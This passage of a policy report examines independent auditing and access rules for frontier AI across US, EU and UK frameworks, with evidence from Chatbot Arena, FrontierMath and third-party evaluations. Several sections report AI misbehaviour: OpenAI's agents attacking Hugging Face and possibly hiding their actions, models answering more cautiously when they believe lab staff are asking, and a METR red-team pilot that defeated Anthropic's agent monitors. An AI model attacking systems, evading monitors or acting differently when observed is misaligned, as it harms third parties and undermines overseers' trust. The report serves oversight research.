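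A new under secretary of commerce would license IVOs, with advice from expert panels. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. The risk of losing a licence gives IVOs a good reason to be strict, which a certificate controlled by developers might not. It may also deter small non-profits. They could instead work as subcontractors. SecureBio, for example, might run the biology tests for a larger IVO, though it would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

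The IVO's task is difficult because the bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Evaluators know how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but few have experience estimating its benefits to medicine or the economy. An overly generous estimate could lead an IVO to accept substantial risk.

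At least every six months, an IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

The annual audit report would go to the developer first. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to federal officials and to any state attorneys general who had asked for it. The bill is unclear about whether the under secretary would see the full report. One provision gives the under secretary a redacted report on request, but another requires the developer to supply an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. Congress should give the under secretary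 the full report, because someone outside the company needs to check whether the redactions were justified.

The duty to hire an IVO would take time to begin. If Congress passed the same text in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due that September. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence in December 2027, developers would have until December 2028 to hire one. If no suitable organisation applied, the duty would never begin.

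ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an advocacy group, starts from the view that no healthy market of such verifiers exists today. Government staff would therefore examine every covered developer at first, and accredited private verifiers would join them later. Eventually each developer would have two verifiers for each type of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. The assigned verifier is a good idea because nobody could accuse the developer of choosing someone sympathetic. But the government would have to recruit examiners from the same small pool of experts, and ARI accepts that this would require dedicated funding and hiring powers.

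The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as auditing. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the bill's targets, so Illinois could lose its annual audits. California's register might survive because it regulates auditors, not developers, but a court would probably have to decide.

### Voluntary testing by the US government

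Federal testing currently depends on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026.

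CAISI's staff can test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give them versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is better access than most outside evaluators get, but the agreements don't extend it to anyone else.

Outsiders can't rely on published results either. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The office published some reports but has stopped, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director.

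Two former officials told the Associated Press that the office's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a part of the White House. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention. Both could happen, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they have while the reports stay unpublished.

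President Trump added another voluntary arrangement on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

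The 30 days therefore come before the trusted partners get the model, not necessarily right before the public does. The government helps to choose these partners, and their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, not to make them independent auditors. An evaluator might be chosen, but the order gives it no right to be. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some academics might see a result without being able to check it.

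*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the detailed framework for this testing. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers can presumably read the terms they are asked to accept, but an evaluator can't tell whether it could qualify.

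The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers' money. They would be a good check on the NSA's technical work, but they depend on government contracts, so they might be less willing to criticise the government's decisions in public.

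The order explicitly bars its use to create mandatory licensing or approval of models. Developers can refuse the tests, which the Congressional Research Service warns could leave gaps. But the Research Service also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. That action may make developers reluctant to refuse a request from the NSA, a kind of pressure that independent evaluators can't apply.

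### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, does involve independent auditors. It is a promise and not a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its text, which sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour.
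2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.

The external auditor's job is therefore to check the company's controls. The auditor might do this by testing a model, for instance by trying to get a harmful request past a filter, but the Accord doesn't entitle it to any particular access. The auditor reports to the board committee. The company doesn't have to publish anything or tell the government what the auditor found.

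Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that lets METR spend four months trying to get a model past its monitors could claim to have kept the promise. Another company could make the same claim after hiring a consultancy for two weeks to confirm that its monitoring software is switched on, even if the consultancy helped to design that software.

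Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but her objection is correct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* likewise notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Desai's remedy needs more care, because accreditation designed for traditional audit firms could exclude the non-profits that are best at testing models. She recognises that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and neither is qualified to assess everything.

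The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may end up defining "auditor" themselves. SAFA, the body that three of them are planning, would be an obvious place to do it. The government could hardly accuse them of breaking the Accord, which doesn't define the term.

Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review whether it is complying.

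The statement set no qualifications for the auditor. It also described the job differently, because monitoring a model's safety is a broader task than checking that the company's controls work. The companies could settle that in their contracts, but they have only four weeks to sign them. OpenAI reached its agreements with four organisations about nine weeks after Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators. A company that starts in December may find it easiest to extend an existing contract or hire a large consultancy for a narrow task.

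### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models by agreement. It is part of the government but not a regulator, and no statute lets it demand access to a model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. The institute has since signed memoranda of understanding with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These memoranda record what the two sides intend to do, and a developer can usually stop cooperating without breaking the law.

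The institute's one advantage in persuading developers is its skill at testing. According to the Associated Press, its budget is about eight times CAISSI's, or roughly $80 million a year. It can pay for specialists and computing power, and a developer may learn something useful from it before a launch. But it gets only the access the developer agrees to provide, and it has to stay on good terms with companies it may need to criticise.

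The institute shares its findings with the developer and publishes some of them, usually without details that could help an attacker. Independent evaluators can sometimes take part as contractors. In 2023, the institute's forerunner, a government taskforce, worked with Apollo Research and the team that became METR. A contractor may get access to a model it couldn't have reached alone, but it works on the government's questions and can publish only what its contract and the developer's agreement allow.

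### The rules compared

| | Status | Must the developer admit anyone? | Who qualifies | What they may see | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Yes, an auditor it hires | An independent third party | Extent of access unclear | People outside the company, at least in part |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 | No | Registered auditors; IVOs with proven expertise | What the developer agrees to show | The client; the state gets IVOs' reports about themselves |
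| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | No | No rule | No rule | The public can read the developer's framework |
| EU AI Act | Enacted; Commission's powers date from August 2026 | Yes, the Commission | The Commission and experts it appoints | The model and, if requested, source code | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Yes, with two exceptions | Skilled, secure evaluators that the developer selects | Internals and versions with few safeguards, "as appropriate" | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
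| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill | Yes, an auditor it hires | Competent auditors with no financial interest in the developer | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under security rules | The developer and officials; the public, after redaction |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Bill | Yes, an IVO it hires | Organisations with a federal licence | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | The government and the developer at the same time |
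| CAISSI agreements | Voluntary | Only if it agrees | Government staff | Models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | The government and the developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | No | The government, then chosen "trusted partners" | Models with advanced hacking abilities | The government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | It has promised to | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator | Not specified | The company's board committee |
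| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Only if it agrees | The institute and sometimes its contractors | What the developer agrees to provide | The institute and the developer; the public, in part |

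## What restricted access has done to scrutiny so far

Most of the new audit laws have not taken effect, so the evidence on access comes from voluntary arrangements between developers and testers. No published study appears to have compared outside scrutiny before and after a group of developers pooled their tests. The nearest evidence comes from two shared tests that some developers could use more than others, a count of how companies responded to outside findings, and a few cases in which outsiders got unusually deep access.

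### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popularity. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

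P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)),

where s_A and s_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes.

Chatbot Arena is only a partial analogy for pooled testing. Competing developers share it, and its operators decide how much use each developer gets out of it. But it has no members, and its voters judge which answer they like, not whether a model is dangerous.

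*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers had entered several unreleased versions of a model under false names and kept the scores of the rejected versions private. It traced 27 such versions entered between January and March 2025 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. It found none from a university laboratory.

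Entering many versions raises a developer's best score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

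Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that keeps only its highest score takes advantage of this noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they were 95% margins, a developer that entered 27 identical copies and kept the best score would gain about 22 points on average from luck alone.

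Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested larger gains, but their paper puts them at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had themselves chosen how much the simulated versions varied. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. Eleven points would raise a model's chance of beating an equally strong model from 50% to about 51.6%. Both sides accept that repeated private attempts help at first, but Arena's figure looks more accurate for versions of equal quality.

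The second complaint was about data. A developer that runs its own model for Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt users send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights received 29.7% between them. Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not the 8.8% it said the paper implied. The dispute is mostly about which models count as open. The 8.8% covers only fully open source models, and adding the models with public weights brings the paper's own total to 38.6%.

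To test whether Chatbot Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different data mixtures. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show the same gain among human voters. The result is still good evidence that a developer with material from a test can do much better on similar questions without building a much better model.

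Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the people who wrote the paper worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena says that any provider could test unreleased models, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025.

The criticism led to changes. Since September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* has allowed every developer to test several unreleased versions. If a model collected votes before its release, the operators mark its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. They also keep a public list of retired models. However, the policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions, and developers still receive the results of unreleased ones privately. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, had complained that Arena's first reply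 did not address this. New votes can correct a lucky score, but the public can't learn from them how many worse versions a company tried first.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is closer to the kind of test a consortium might keep secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created this set of very difficult mathematics problems to measure what frontier models can do. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50.

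OpenAI had access to many of Epoch's problems and solutions before it announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024. According to The Decoder, most of the people who wrote the problems believed that only Epoch would use their work. Their non-disclosure agreements covered only the secrecy of the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership with OpenAI, particularly with the mathematicians.

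OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath material. A commenter on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. Nobody appears to have shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't verify that OpenAI had kept it. OpenAI's competitors also had no similar chance to study the problems.

The held-out set provides a partial check. A model that had memorised answers should do better on the 250 problems OpenAI could see than on the 50 it couldn't. But 50 problems is a small sample. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap would have to be around 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so cheating that produced a smaller gap could easily go unnoticed.

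Epoch AI has since adopted a fairer rule for a newer collection of unsolved problems. On its *FrontierMath* page for these problems, it offers paid access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and promises to grant it "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". The fee may still keep out a small laboratory, but a developer can no longer buy an advantage over its rivals. Developers also can't memorise the solutions, because nobody has found them yet.

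The FrontierMath case shows that a developer can pay for a test, see most of it and announce a score on it before the public learns about the arrangement. A consortium would give all its members that advantage. This would be fairer to the members but wouldn't help outsiders.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

Restricting outside testing matters less if developers ignore the results. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence that developers do this. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and counted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

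They then narrowed these down to 211 unfavourable findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could point to a real hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For each, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document the response publicly and link it explicitly to the finding.

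They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Casper and his co-authors found that 40 of the 211 findings had influenced government policy in some documented way, but only one had led to binding action.

Companies may have acted on more than 14% of the warnings, because the count treats a company as not having responded if it fixed a weakness quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had secretly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. But a company can also announce a fix that doesn't work. The count also depends on what the researchers considered proportionate, and Casper has argued in earlier work that auditors need deeper access.

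The study's main limitation for pooled testing is that it doesn't compare different kinds of access. It doesn't show whether companies respond more often to embedded evaluators than to academics with ordinary accounts, or more often to rivals than to either group. It does provide a baseline, because a later study could apply the same criteria to a consortium's findings, but outsiders could repeat the count only if the consortium published them.

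### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case of outsiders getting deep access by invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

Two METR employees took part, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. OpenAI originally gave them two days in its offices at the end of July. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They also spoke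 in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The extra visits improved the report. Until the third, for example, the investigators thought a name in the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent. They would have published that mistake if they had stopped after two days.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire limited audit to cost. A smaller organisation without such credits could have received the same transcripts but been unable to analyse them in time.

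OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The first six covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did, their reasoning, and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned fixes would be enough. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

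METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes a removal. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is considerably better than having to trust OpenAI.

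The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves. They thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the message board's records in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

The investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents lied in their analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have caught them if they had.

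A second case suggests what invited outsiders can find before anything goes wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. A shared test set could not have revealed these, because they were in the company's own monitoring.

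The two cases are good evidence that deep access is useful. But both companies gave METR this access voluntarily, so the cases are not good evidence that developers will offer it when they expect an embarrassing result.

### Testing without an invitation

Testing that needs no permission can cover more companies, but in less depth. Anyone with an account can send the same prompts to several companies' released models and publish a comparison, even if those companies have never invited an evaluator. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has a public tracker of this kind, dated December 2026. METR, by contrast, could explain one company's incident in detail, but its report doesn't show whether Google's agents would have done the same thing.

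A public comparison covers only finished products, so a tester can't easily tell a safer model from a better filter. It also leaves out versions that only employees use, and can't show whether anyone at the company reads the monitors' warnings. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, but METR's account supports the argument, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

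Another complication is that models may behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks but changed what they told the models about the user. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the user worked for an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

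If this effect is real, a pool in which developers test each other's models might make the models look slightly more careful than they are with the public. Nobody seems to have tested that, and hiding the testers' identity would be an easy way to reduce the risk. The risk is also a modest reason to keep some testers who don't work for a developer and don't write prompts like people who do.

### Access without enough people to use it

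The title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, sums up a different problem. An evaluator can be allowed to see almost everything and still be unable to support a conclusion.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko more bluntly that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving it none, because auditors mainly need access to people. That is an exaggeration, since METR learned a great deal from transcripts, but its experience partly supports him. Most of its 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even at 1 million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators needed OpenAI's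 researchers to explain how the data had been put together, and AI agents to find the parts worth reading.

Access to staff could also make auditors less independent. Chiodo warns that auditors who join the staff for drinks every Friday will find it difficult to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither offers a case in which this has happened at an AI company. The worry is reasonable, but rotating evaluators between companies is probably better than keeping them away from the staff who understand the systems.

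There are also very few evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside. The same outside organisations appear repeatedly, and some receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. These figures exclude any work that developers didn't cite, so they may understate the amount of outside testing. They also count a quick test and a long investigation equally.

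Chiodo thinks an audit team should include an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. By this standard, METR's team of three was large enough to answer some questions about one incident but far too small to audit OpenAI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Scarcity would normally give evaluators some power to demand better terms, but while outside testing is voluntary, a developer can release a model without it. New auditors alone would not change this, and they could weaken the position of existing ones by giving developers more firms to choose from.

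### What a members-only pool could change

The table applies this evidence to a pool that only developers can use. "Observed" means that somebody has documented the effect in shared AI testing, "inferred" means that it follows from evidence about something similar, and "untested" means that nobody appears to have measured it.

| Possible effect | Good or bad for scrutiny | Status | Closest evidence |
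|---|---|---|---|
| Some developers see more of a test than others | Bad | Observed | Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath |
| That access raises their scores | Bad | Inferred | Training on Chatbot Arena data raised scores on ArenaHard |
| Pooled tests replace outside ones | Bad | Untested | None |
| Members decide which risks count | Bad | Inferred | OpenAI and METR agreed the limits of METR's investigation |
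| Rivals find faults in each other's models | Good | Observed once | The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Testing becomes cheaper | Good, if outsiders can use the tools | Inferred | METR needed about $400,000 in credits for one investigation |
| Results become comparable | Good | Observed in an open test, untested in a closed one | Chatbot Arena |

A shared testing pool would probably do the most damage if it replaced outside tests. A developer that can cite a score from a respected consortium has less reason to have its staff work with METR or SecureBio. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement and support a developer's own, so its members have at least not announced a plan to replace them. Researchers could check for replacement by repeating the count of system cards a year after a pool opens. A fall in the outside share to well below 32% would suggest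 replacement but not prove it, because some outside work might have moved into embedded assessments that system cards don't mention.

A pool could also narrow the range of risks that anyone studies. OpenAI's limits applied to one investigation, and METR could list what it had left out, but a consortium's choices would affect much of the industry. If it built good tests for virology and none for manipulation of users, evaluators with little money would tend to choose virology because the tools already existed. A pool might also broaden testing by getting every member to test for a risk that most of them had neglected.

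Cheaper testing would help independent evaluators only if they could use the shared tools. Otherwise, there would be more testing overall, but independent evaluators would do a smaller share of it.

Comparable results are the most promising benefit, because Chatbot Arena has already put 243 models on one scale. Its history also shows that a common test isn't enough if developers can choose which attempts to report. For example, a score of 60% on the secret set of 300 virology questions would require stronger safeguards. A model with a 61% chance of answering each question correctly should usually reach that score. If its developer ran the test ten times and reported only the lowest score, that score would average about 57%. The keeper of the questions could prevent this by recording every run and publishing the number of attempts beside the score.
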